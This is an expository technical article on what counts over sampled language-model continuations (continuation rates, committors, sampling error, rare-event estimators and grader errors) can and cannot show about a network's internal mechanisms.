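# What sampling a language model's continuations can and cannot show about its internals

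## What is measured when continuations are sampled from a fixed prefix

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot writes by computing these probabilities, picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The pick usually involves chance, so the same opening can lead to many different continuations. To measure how a model behaves, researchers fix an opening, let the model continue it many times, and count how often an outcome they care about occurs, such as a particular answer, a harmful action or a memorised passage from a book.

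Safety evaluators use such counts to estimate how often a model will produce harmful text, and search programs use them to choose which half-finished solution to a maths problem to work on further. But people also treat the resulting percentage as evidence about the inside of the network. If 95 of 100 continuations end in the same answer, they may conclude that the model had already decided on it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) counts outcomes in this way and interprets certainty in the output as the degree of the model's belief. Other people infer a plan, stored knowledge or a motive. Whether any of these inferences is justified depends first on what the percentage measures.

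### From text to a sampled token

The prefix is the text from which continuations start, meaning the prompt plus any part of the response already written. Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. An evaluator has to fix the prefix token by token, because even a small change to it can greatly change the probabilities of the continuations. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave the older model GPT-2 the opening "In the kingdom of the blind, the" and found a probability of 0.98 for the token that begins the rest of the proverb, "one-eyed man is king". When they added a single space to the end of the opening, which changed the sequence of tokens, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most likely continuation began "ills of the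 world".

Given a prefix, the network carries out a forward pass. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers and sends these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a recursion in which layer zero is the input and each later layer's activations are a fixed function of the previous layer's. The forward pass ends by producing a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With fixed weights (the numbers set by training) and exact arithmetic, the same prefix always gives the same activations, which together make up the network state, and the same next-token probabilities.

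Chance enters after the model has computed the next-token probabilities, when a sampling rule uses them to choose one token. Simmons (2025) makes this separation explicit in *Heads or Tails* by describing a sampling function that takes two inputs, the next-token probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1. Given both inputs, the sampling function is also deterministic. If the vocabulary is laid out along a line of length 1, with each token taking up a length equal to its probability, the random number is a position on that line, and the function returns the token there.

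Sampling rules differ in how they adjust the model's probabilities before drawing a token. A setting called temperature makes likely tokens more likely when it is below 1 and makes the probabilities more even when it is above 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one (*Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing*, 2026). At temperature zero, the rule always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding, so every continuation from the same prefix is identical. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if a model wrote a response greedily, restarting it greedily from any point in that response reproduces the rest of it. The answer stays the same because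 the decoding is deterministic, so this doesn't show that the model settled on the answer early.

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how this can change a model's output. A server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. Two nearly tied tokens can then swap places, so that greedy decoding picks "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also reports that greedy runs diverge, and that fixing the random number generator's seed does not always prevent this. Engineers can write routines that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, with some loss of speed. An evaluator who needs exactly the same network state on every run has to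 control for these rounding differences.

Apart from rounding differences, all continuations of one prefix start from the same network state. They diverge only when the random numbers select different tokens, and from then on the network is processing different texts. So if 70 of 100 continuations end in "yes" and 30 in "no", this does not mean that the network was leaning towards "yes" in 70 runs and towards "no" in the other 30 when the prefix ended.

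This matters most for models that reason in writing, because a random draw in the middle of the reasoning can settle an answer that the prefix left open. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the current British head of state. The model may start by writing down the year, and the answer that follows is Queen Elizabeth if the sampled year is 2021 and King Charles if it is 2024.

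### The continuation rate

Write x for the prefix and A for the target, the set of continuations that count as hits. The continuation rate is

q(x) = P(the continuation falls in A | prefix x, sampling rule)

The target can be a simple test, such as whether the last line contains "yes", or a grader's verdict. Bigelow and colleagues had a second language model extract the final answer from each text. The evaluator also needs a stopping rule and a policy for continuations that reach the length limit before they give an answer. These count as misses below. Changing any of these choices defines a different q, even though the network stays the same.

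In principle, one could compute q(x) exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the continuations in A. The probability of each continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. But A contains far too many continuations to list, so evaluators draw n independent continuations, count the k hits and report k/n. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate formally as the expected value of a function that equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The estimate k/n equals q(x) on average, and its typical error shrinks as n grows.

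This quantity has several names. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls it the continuation value of a prefix and recommends it as the ideal score for a search program that must commit to one partial solution and finish it once. That paper also allows graded outcomes, while q(x) covers only hits and misses. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, call it the oracle potential, because an estimator that had it for every prefix would have no sampling error.

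Every continuation has to begin with some token v, and this gives the rate a useful structure. The chance of a hit is the chance that v comes next and that the rest then reaches the target, added up over all possible v:

q(x) = Σᵥ p(v | x) · q(xv)

Here p(v | x) is the probability of v after temperature and cut-offs are applied, and xv is the prefix with v added at the end. The second factor is also a continuation rate because only the text carries over from one step to the next, so the model continues exactly as if the evaluator had supplied xv. The recursion stops when a continuation ends, where q is 1 if the finished text is in A and 0 otherwise.

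The average of q after one more sampled token equals q before that token. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes it in the usual way, as a fair game in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their present holdings. For a yes-or-no outcome in language models, *BRIAR* (2026) states that the rate along a sampled path stays between 0 and 1, has no expected drift, and ends at 0 or 1, depending on the outcome.

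The distribution of answers can change a lot within a single text even if it does not drift on average. Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer a trivia question with greedy decoding, then resampled continuations from successive points in the response. Continuations from the first part of the response mostly gave the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

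### A worked example

Suppose that after the prefix x the next token is either a, with probability 0.6, or b, with probability 0.4. Suppose also that q(xa) = 0.9 and q(xb) = 0.15. Then

q(x) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60

The rate rises by 0.30 if a comes next and falls by 0.45 if b comes next. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes are 0.18 up and 0.18 down, so they cancel, as the recursion requires.

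The forward pass on x produces the probabilities of the two tokens, but not the 0.9 or the 0.15. Each of those is an average over further branches, and the network processes a branch only if generation reaches it. The 0.60 comes from weighting these two averages by the token probabilities and adding the results. (One token probability is also 0.6, but this is a coincidence, since the rate would be 0.64 if q(xb) were 0.25.) The program generates text from next-token probabilities one step at a time and never needs the sum. Nothing in this process stores the 0.60, which summarises the possible futures of x. A particular network might also forecast its own ending and hold something close to 0.60 in its activations, but the value of q(x) does not establish that it does.

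The rate can also change without any change to the network. If the sampling rule picks greedily at this step and samples as before afterwards, the next token is always *a*, and q(x) rises from 0.60 to 0.90. A rate quoted without its sampling rule is therefore incomplete.

In the same example, sorting transcripts by outcome creates a trend whatever the network is doing internally. Suppose a researcher keeps only the transcripts that ended in a hit and plots q along them. Of the 0.60 that hit, 0.54 went through a, which is nine in ten. The average rate after the first token is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.825 among these transcripts. The plotted line climbs from 0.60 to 0.825 and eventually to 1, which looks like growing confidence. For the transcripts that missed, the line falls from 0.60 to about 0.26 and then to 0.

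### The committor

Chemists and climate scientists call the same quantity the committor. For a system that moves partly at random and two regions of its possible configurations, A and B, *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) defines the committor of a configuration as the probability that a trajectory from there reaches B before A. The two regions might be two shapes of a protein or two patterns of a turbulent flow, and the same group has used committors to study how predictable El Niño events are. The direct way to estimate a committor is to start many trajectories from the configuration, run each until it reaches A or B, and calculate the fraction that reached B first.

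For a language model, the prefix corresponds to the configuration, continuations to trajectories, the target to B, and every way of finishing outside the target to A. The theory requires that the future depend only on the present state, and a text model meets this condition because the prefix contains everything written so far. Chemists currently use the method. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026) fits a formula for the committor of retinal, a light-sensitive molecule that changes shape, using only a record of which end state each simulated trajectory reached first.

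A molecular configuration with a committor of 0.95 will very probably end up in the product state, but chemists don't conclude from this that the molecule contains the number 0.95 or is aiming at the product. The committor describes where a configuration stands relative to possible outcomes, under given laws of motion. Similarly, the rate of an outcome among a language model's sampled continuations doesn't by itself show that the model contains a forecast of that outcome. A language model is not much like a molecule, though. It has been trained on an enormous amount of text, and it could well contain forecasts of its own output.

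In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) brought the term into work on language models. They study masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. The committor here is the probability that a half-filled text will end up satisfying some constraint, such as containing certain words, and they estimate it by completing the text repeatedly. They compute it twice for the same half-filled text, once with a steering technique called classifier-free guidance switched on for the remaining steps and once with it off. Tests with LLaDA-Instruct covered 13 kinds of task with 200 prompts each, and in every kind guidance helped some prompts and harmed others. The committor of a half-filled text therefore depends on how the text is continued, just as q(x) in the example depended on the sampling rule.

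Zhou and colleagues also show that the climb from conditioning on success equals the variance of the committor at the next step divided by the committor's present value. In the worked example this is 0.135 / 0.60 = 0.225, which is the step from 0.60 to 0.825. They define the commitment in their title by what happens to the success rate when guidance stops, so the term does not imply a decision inside the network.

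### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose that 95 of 100 continuations sampled from a prefix end in "yes". The weakest claim we can make is about the output, namely that the continuation rate for "yes" is near 0.95 under the stated sampling rule. We will call this the rate claim. The count supports it directly, subject to sampling error. When the rate is close to 1, the model's behaviour is nearly determinate in this respect.

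The information claim is that the network state carries information about the outcome. In a loose sense this is true of every prefix, because the prefix determines the state, and the prefix, the weights and the sampling rule together determine q. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) therefore argues that research on deterministic models cannot be looking for knowledge that is absent from the input, and should ask how the network represents and organises what the input already contains. A claim worth testing is that a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can predict the outcome better than a comparable classifier that sees only the text. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that probes can predict, before the first token of output, whether a model will later decline to answer a question or break a required format.

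Information that can be read from a network's activations may still have no effect on its output. The use claim is that the information does affect what the network goes on to write, and testing it requires changing the activations and observing the output. Joshi and colleagues use refusals of harmful requests to explain why reading the activations is not enough. If a probe can tell from one layer whether the model will refuse, an earlier layer may encode some other feature that affects both the probed layer's activations and the refusal. Only an intervention on the probed layer can show whether its own activations influence the refusal. In everyday language, people often make use claims without this test. "The model had decided on yes" is at least a use claim, because it asserts that a state inside the network represents "yes" and steers the output towards it, even though it sounds like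 a report that 95 out of 100 continuations said yes.

Zhang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct work out whether the sum of four numbers is even, in five lines that end with a verdict. At each token before the verdict, they computed the log of the ratio between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" if it had to give the verdict there. Because this score comes from a forced answer, it can differ from the rate at which free continuations reach "yes". A linear readout from a single layer recovered the score with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96 across three versions of the task. When they steered the activations, the score shifted slightly but rarely changed sign, and the final answers did not reliably flip. These results give good support to the claim that the activations contain information about the score, but little to the claim that the model uses that information to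 reach its answer. However, the steering experiment was a small pilot, and a better-chosen intervention might have had a larger effect.

The algorithm claim goes further and names a procedure, such as the network looking ahead to the ending and picking words that lead there. Even a successful intervention is consistent with more than one procedure. When changing some activations makes a model refuse, Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new ways of tricking the model. Sion makes a similar point with an agent that turns left at a junction. It may have weighed both paths, repeated a stored response to a familiar scene, or followed a local rule, and all three would produce the same turn. Finding the untaken path in the agent's activations would not show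 which of these happened, because a network can hold information about a possible future without having worked through it step by step.

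## How precise the estimate is and what it depends on

Because the continuations are independent, the number of hits among n of them follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The typical error of the estimate k/n, called its standard error, is

SE = √(q(1 − q) / n)

With 60 hits in 100 continuations, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate, which stays reliable when the rate is close to 0 or 1, runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.69. With 95 hits in 100, it runs from 0.89 to 0.98. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many.

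Comparing two prefixes takes more samples, because both estimates are noisy. Suppose a particular sentence raises the rate from 0.60 to 0.70. An evaluator using a test at the 5% level needs about 350 continuations from each prefix to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 from each, the evaluator would miss it about two times in three. Detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 with the same 80% chance takes nearly 1,500 from each.

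The formula doesn't work when there are no hits, because it gives an error of zero. We can instead find an upper bound by solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, where q is the true rate at which zero hits in n continuations would have a 5% chance of occurring. The answer is close to 3/n, so the upper bound is about 3% after zero hits in 100 continuations and about 0.3% after zero hits in 1,000.

### Scanning a response for changes

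Researchers often resample from every position in a response to find where the rate shifts. A response of 200 tokens gives about 200 prefixes. If a researcher tests each of them for a change at the 5% level, about ten tests will be positive even if the rate never changes. With 100 continuations per prefix and a constant rate of 0.60, the biggest jump between neighbouring estimates will typically be around 0.20. Dividing the 5% level by 200 keeps false positives rare, but then detecting a real change from 0.60 to 0.70 takes about 920 continuations per prefix, or 184,000 for one response.

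Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, reduce the amount of sampling needed by combining counts from neighbouring prefixes. They start with a greedily decoded response and, at each position, branch on every next token with a probability of at least 0.05. They sample S continuations from each branch, record the final answers to a multiple-choice question, and weight each branch's results by the probability of its first token. Leaving out the less likely tokens works like a cut-off in the sampling rule, so the result can differ slightly from q(x).

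To check how much of the variation between positions was sampling noise, they first drew 1,000 continuations per branch for two questions, split these into batches and measured how far the batches disagreed. The disagreement fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, and was within 2% of what independent draws would produce. Most small wiggles in such a curve therefore come from sampling and need not mean that the model is reacting to each token. With heavy sampling, the curves were flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, separated by a few sharp changes. This fits the idea that a few tokens determine the answer, though testing it requires editing the text.

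Their method uses this pattern. A change-point algorithm divides the response into segments, adding a boundary only where it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. The method averages the counts only within each segment, so that it doesn't blur a real jump, and gives nearby positions more weight. To choose the penalty and the width of the averaging, they hold back some samples and see which settings predict them best.

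They tested the method on 100 multiple-choice questions, using 200 continuations per branch as the reference. The table gives the factor by which smoothing multiplied the effective number of samples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Continuations per branch | Resampling at every token | Resampling at every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The savings come mostly from the flat stretches. At the largest changes, where the answer distribution shifted by 0.20 or more, smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw counts. Resampling at widely spaced tokens can also miss a change. With 30 continuations per branch, the error near sharp changes rose from 0.067 when Bigelow and colleagues resampled every fourth token to 0.159 at every sixteenth, then levelled off because the method was no longer detecting the change. The method's 90% intervals contained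 the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, and they advise against using these intervals. I would therefore treat a detected change as a place to look, and take fresh samples on both sides to confirm it. The evidence also covers only two 8-billion-parameter models, and an AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

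### Rare targets

If each continuation has probability q of reaching a target, the chance that n continuations all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 100 misses the target 90% of the time and a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares single answers with large samples, using 313 harmful requests, five models and an automated grader. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

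Measuring a small rate precisely is much harder than finding one hit. For a rate of one in 100,000, a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about ten million continuations. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws continuations from an altered model that produces hits more often and then corrects for the alteration. If p(y) is the probability of continuation y under the original model, r(y) its probability under the altered one, and h(y) is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the estimate is

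q̂ = (1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / r(yᵢ)

One way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers is to sample from an altered version whose activations are steered towards such answers. Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as one thousandth of a hit. The estimate is correct on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, so the method mixes in some of the original's next-token probabilities or switches back to the original after the first few tokens. It reportedly matches the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

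This estimator uses activations only to find hits more often. The correction removes the effect of the steering, leaving an estimate of the original model's continuation rate, which provides no more information about the mechanism than a plain count would.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested this method with 1,024 samples per estimate. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% from rates measured with 10,000 plain samples. Their own method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. There is reason for some caution about the exact figures, because they ran each method only five times and were testing a competitor to their own. But the retest suggests that how many samples the method saves depends on the prompts and on how well the altered model suits them.

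Weighted ensemble sampling does not change the model. It generates many partial responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group those with similar activations. It then copies responses in groups with few responses, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the responses' weights to keep each group's total probability the same. Later in the response, it groups by the grader's score instead. The grouping works best when partial responses in the same group have similar continuation rates, but the estimate is right on average under any grouping.

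The gain over plain sampling was modest in the case they report in most detail. A small story-writing model continued one opening with a toxic story at a rate of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best of the main versions was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples, while a version that grouped only by the grader's score was less precise than plain sampling. Even for the best version, the estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the rate itself. The reference rate is also imprecise. It comes from about a million plain samples, which works out at 13 hits, so its standard error is more than a quarter of its value. Differences of a few per cent from this reference can't show which method is more accurate.

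An evaluator who can see the next-token probabilities can also get a more precise estimate from plain samples. In the earlier example, the next token is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4, and the continuation rates after them are 0.9 and 0.15. Sampling 100 continuations from the original prefix gives a standard error of 0.049. Sampling 50 after *a* and 50 after *b*, then weighting the two results by 0.6 and 0.4, lowers it to 0.032, because chance no longer affects how many continuations begin with each token.

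Re and colleagues extend this idea to every token. They use a function called a potential, which assigns each prefix a number, ideally a good guess at its continuation rate. As the model writes, this guess rises or falls with each token. Their estimator replaces each actual change with the average change over all possible next tokens, which it calculates from probabilities the model has already produced. The estimate is right on average even if the guesses are bad, but bad guesses can make it noisier than a plain count.

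How much this helps depends on how easily one can guess the rate. To estimate how often GPT-2 writes a given sequence of words, one can calculate the chance that the model completes the sequence once it has started. For half of the sequences with usable measurements, the estimator needed at most 1.3% of the computation that plain sampling would take for the same precision. No such shortcut exists for most outcomes that depend on the whole text. Re and colleagues had to learn the potentials from samples when they tried to improve Dorman and colleagues' importance-sampling estimator of the chance that a story's readability score falls within a given band. The variance fell by a median of 12%, which is equivalent to adding about 900,000 stories to an experiment that used 6.7 million.

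### Rare outputs over random inputs

Some papers on rare outputs estimate a different probability that is easy to mistake for a continuation rate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a small model, decoding greedily, outputs a particular token on randomly drawn inputs. The greedy output is fixed for any given input, so only the choice of input is random, and each input's continuation rate is either 0 or 1. A probability of one in a million in their setting means that one input in a million produces the token every time, whereas a continuation rate of one in a million means that the same prefix produces the target once in a million attempts.

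"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches on tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, while activation extrapolation avoids this search. The main version of activation extrapolation records the activations for a sample of n inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent. This gives n² artificial cases, and the method counts how many of them would output the token. Importance sampling did better in the paper's tests.

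However, they scored the estimates with a measure that is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They knew these from about four billion plain samples, but nobody who needs such an estimate in practice would have them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts zeros and needs no adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

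Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that searches the space of activations in stages. When over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on two of the three models and tied with the recombination method on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombination method performed best, because it tends to overestimate. So the earlier finding in favour of importance sampling depended partly on the adjustment, and the choice of method now depends on which kind of error matters more. The new method also relies on a fitted description of how activations are distributed, and it can go badly wrong where that description is poor.

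### Errors by the grader

The calculations so far assume the grader is always right. Suppose a model produces harmful text in 0.1% of continuations, and the grader catches all of it but also flags 1% of harmless continuations. Out of 10,000 continuations, it will flag the 10 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. The observed rate is then 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 91% of the flagged continuations are harmless. Sampling more continuations doesn't correct this error, because it only narrows the interval around 1.1%.

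If the grader catches a share s of true hits and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the rate it reports is

q_obs = s·q + f·(1 − q)

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve this for q, but when the target is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to f. In the example, using 0.9% instead of 1% for f doubles the estimate of q from 0.1% to 0.2%. Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless continuations with known labels. Reading the 110 flagged continuations by hand takes much less work and removes the false hits, though it won't find true hits that the grader missed. When the target is common, missed hits matter more than false ones. If the true rate is 0.95 and the grader catches 95% of the hits, the reported rate will be about 0.90.

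False positives matter more when we count the requests that produce at least one flagged answer. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never did anything harmful. Angell and colleagues found at least one flagged answer for 17.9% of requests with Olmo-3-7B, so their grader did not make errors at that rate evenly across requests for that model. They list grader errors among the limits of their work. Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, including false positives.

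### What changes the rate when the weights stay the same

Temperature changes the probability of every token and can raise or lower the rate. Suppose the evaluator lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5 at the first step of the example above. The probability of *a* rises from 0.60 to 0.69, and the continuation rate rises from 0.60 to 0.67. If *b* had led to the higher rate, the same change would have lowered the overall rate.

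Sampling cut-offs can rule out a rare output. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only after writing a token that has probability 0.02, and then only half the time, so the rate of harmful answers is 1%. If the other two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.28, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps those two and discards the one that can lead to the harmful answer. The rate under this rule is then zero, however many samples are drawn.

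A length limit changes the estimated rate when it cuts off continuations that would have reached the target later. Suppose 60% of continuations would eventually answer "yes", but 20% of all continuations are cut off before they answer, and three quarters of those would have answered "yes". Counting the unfinished continuations as misses gives a rate of 45%, while leaving them out gives 56%. The limit can also distort comparisons between prefixes, because a continuation that starts near the end of a response has less left to write and is less likely to be cut off. The estimated rate may then rise along the response only because fewer continuations are cut off.

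The estimate also depends on how the target is defined. When Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counts as toxic from 5 to 3, the measured rate for one story opening rose more than sixfold, from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The wording of the prefix can have an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful answers was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with one of the rewrites. They chose the rewrite with the highest estimate, so a typical rewrite would change the rate less, but the example shows that the rate for one wording can be far from the rate for another wording of the same request.

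The rounding differences described earlier matter most under greedy decoding. If "eggs" and "butter", at 0.500 and 0.499, swap places, the greedy rate of "eggs" as the next word falls from 1 to 0. At temperature 1, it changes by about 0.001. For sampled text, a useful standard is distributional reproducibility, *Stochastic CHAOS*'s term for repeated runs giving the same frequencies of outcomes even though individual texts differ. An evaluator can check this by repeating the whole measurement on another day or machine and seeing whether the two rates differ by more than expected from their standard errors.

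A continuation rate depends on the model, the sampling rule, the prefix and the grader. If one evaluator reports 0.45 and another 0.67 for the same model, both can be right, and the difference may have nothing to do with what happens inside the network.

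## Why equal continuation rates can come from different mechanisms

An evaluator who knew a model's exact continuation rate for every prefix and target still could not tell from those rates alone how the network computes its output.

Two networks can give the same next-token probabilities after every prefix while computing them differently. We call such networks behaviourally equivalent. The recursion for q computes every continuation rate from the next-token probabilities and the sampling rule, using no other fact about the network. Behaviourally equivalent networks sampled with the same rule therefore have the same continuation rate for every prefix and target, so we cannot tell from any set of rates, however large, which network produced it.

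The second premise is easiest to check in a trivial case. At its last step, a language model has a score z for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e⁵, so every probability stays the same. The network's internal numbers have changed without affecting its behaviour, but few people would call this a different mechanism.

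A network that adds two whole numbers below 100 could look up the answer in a stored table of all 10,000 sums, or it could follow a rule by adding the units, carrying if necessary, and adding the tens. If two networks use these different methods, never make mistakes, and respond identically to all other text, their continuation rates will be the same. But damage would affect them differently, because losing one table entry spoils one sum, while losing the part that carries spoils every sum that needs a carry.

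*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the full image shows the network's output for every pixel. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks without a fixed goal. The researchers trained another to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The two images match, but pictures of what each neuron computes look very different. The evolved network comes close to having one component for each feature of the image, while the trained network splits single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated ones. When the researchers varied the weights, networks of the evolved kind were much better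 at producing sensible variations on the image.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as pairs of representations that agree on observed outputs but disagree under intervention. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar internal disorganisation, but their experiments cover only small image-drawing networks. The argument about continuation rates depends only on such pairs existing.

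### Three mechanisms behind a rate of 0.9

In practice, evaluators usually face the milder problem that many different sets of next-token probabilities can produce the same continuation rate for one prefix. Measuring rates for more prefixes helps distinguish them.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by writing two sentences of reasoning and then a verdict. The continuation rate for "yes" is 0.90, and the first sentence favours "yes" in 90% of continuations. At least three kinds of network could produce these figures.

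In a steering network, processing the question produces an internal representation of "yes", which makes later sentences that support "yes" more likely. The first sentence favours "yes" with probability 0.9. If it does, the second sentence also favours "yes" with probability 0.95. If the first favours "no", the second still favours "yes" with probability 0.45 because of the representation. The verdict always matches the second sentence, so the rate of "yes" verdicts is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

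A network with separate routes has learned ten lines of reasoning. It picks one with equal probability and follows it from sentence to sentence, without representing the verdict in advance. Nine of the ten end in "yes", so the probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.

A network with a last-step bias writes the same first sentences, but at the verdict it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 whatever reasoning came before.

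The evaluator can now add a first sentence to the prefix, taken from one of the continuations already sampled, and measure the rate again.

| Prefix | Steering | Separate routes | Last-step bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Question and a sentence favouring "yes" | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Question and a sentence favouring "no" | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The sentence favouring "no" is a much better test. With 20 continuations, we would expect about 9 hits from the steering network, none from the one with separate routes and 18 from the one with the last-step bias. Telling a rate of 0.95 from a rate of 0.90 would take a few hundred continuations.

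Other prefixes test other parts of each mechanism. The evaluator could tell the model to write "no" if the claim is true and "yes" if it is false. A bias towards the word "yes" at the last step would leave the rate of "yes" at 0.90. In the network with separate routes, the rate would fall to 0.10 if the reasoning concerns the claim and the network applies the new labels correctly. For the steering network, the result depends on whether it represents the word "yes" or the truth of the claim. The evaluator could also forbid the ten familiar lines of reasoning. A steering network might then reach "yes" by other reasoning, but the network with separate routes would have no route left to it.

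However, these tests rule out only the versions of the mechanisms described here. A network with more routes could match the steering network in every row without representing the verdict in advance, if its routes were arranged so that 45% of second sentences return to "yes" after a first sentence favouring "no". If the evaluator forbids certain lines of reasoning, a network with enough alternative lines can still match the steering network. Each new prefix rules out some candidates, but those that remain after every possible prefix are behaviourally equivalent, so more sampling can't distinguish them.

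### What a difference in rates establishes

We can conclude from behaviour alone that a network retains and uses some difference between two prefixes x and x′ if they have different continuation rates for the same target. Suppose the next-token probabilities after x and x′ were equal, and stayed equal whatever text y the evaluator added to both. The recursion would then give both prefixes the same rate. So if the rates differ, the probabilities must differ after at least one text y, and the only difference in the input at that point is the one between x and x′.

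When two prefixes produce different continuation rates, the rates don't show when the network worked out anything from the difference between the prefixes. Most current language models are transformers, which can use activations stored at all earlier positions when they process a new token. Suppose Anna puts her key in a red box in one version of a story and a blue box in another, and twenty sentences later the story asks for the colour of the box. The rate for "red" may be near 1 in the first version and near 0 in the second. The network may have linked the key to the colour when it processed the first sentence, or it may have retrieved the colour only when the question came. In both cases, the state just before the question differs between the versions, because it includes the activations for "red" or "blue". We can't tell from the rates whether that state also contained the answer.

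Equal continuation rates do not show that a model is in the same internal state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a data source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1 followed by 0 can't tell which of the two was the random bit. For both observers, the next symbol has a one in two chance of being 0. The symbol after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer, but has only a one in four chance of being 0 for the second. An evaluator who counts only the next symbol would therefore measure the same rate after both prefixes, even though they lead to different predictions about later symbols.

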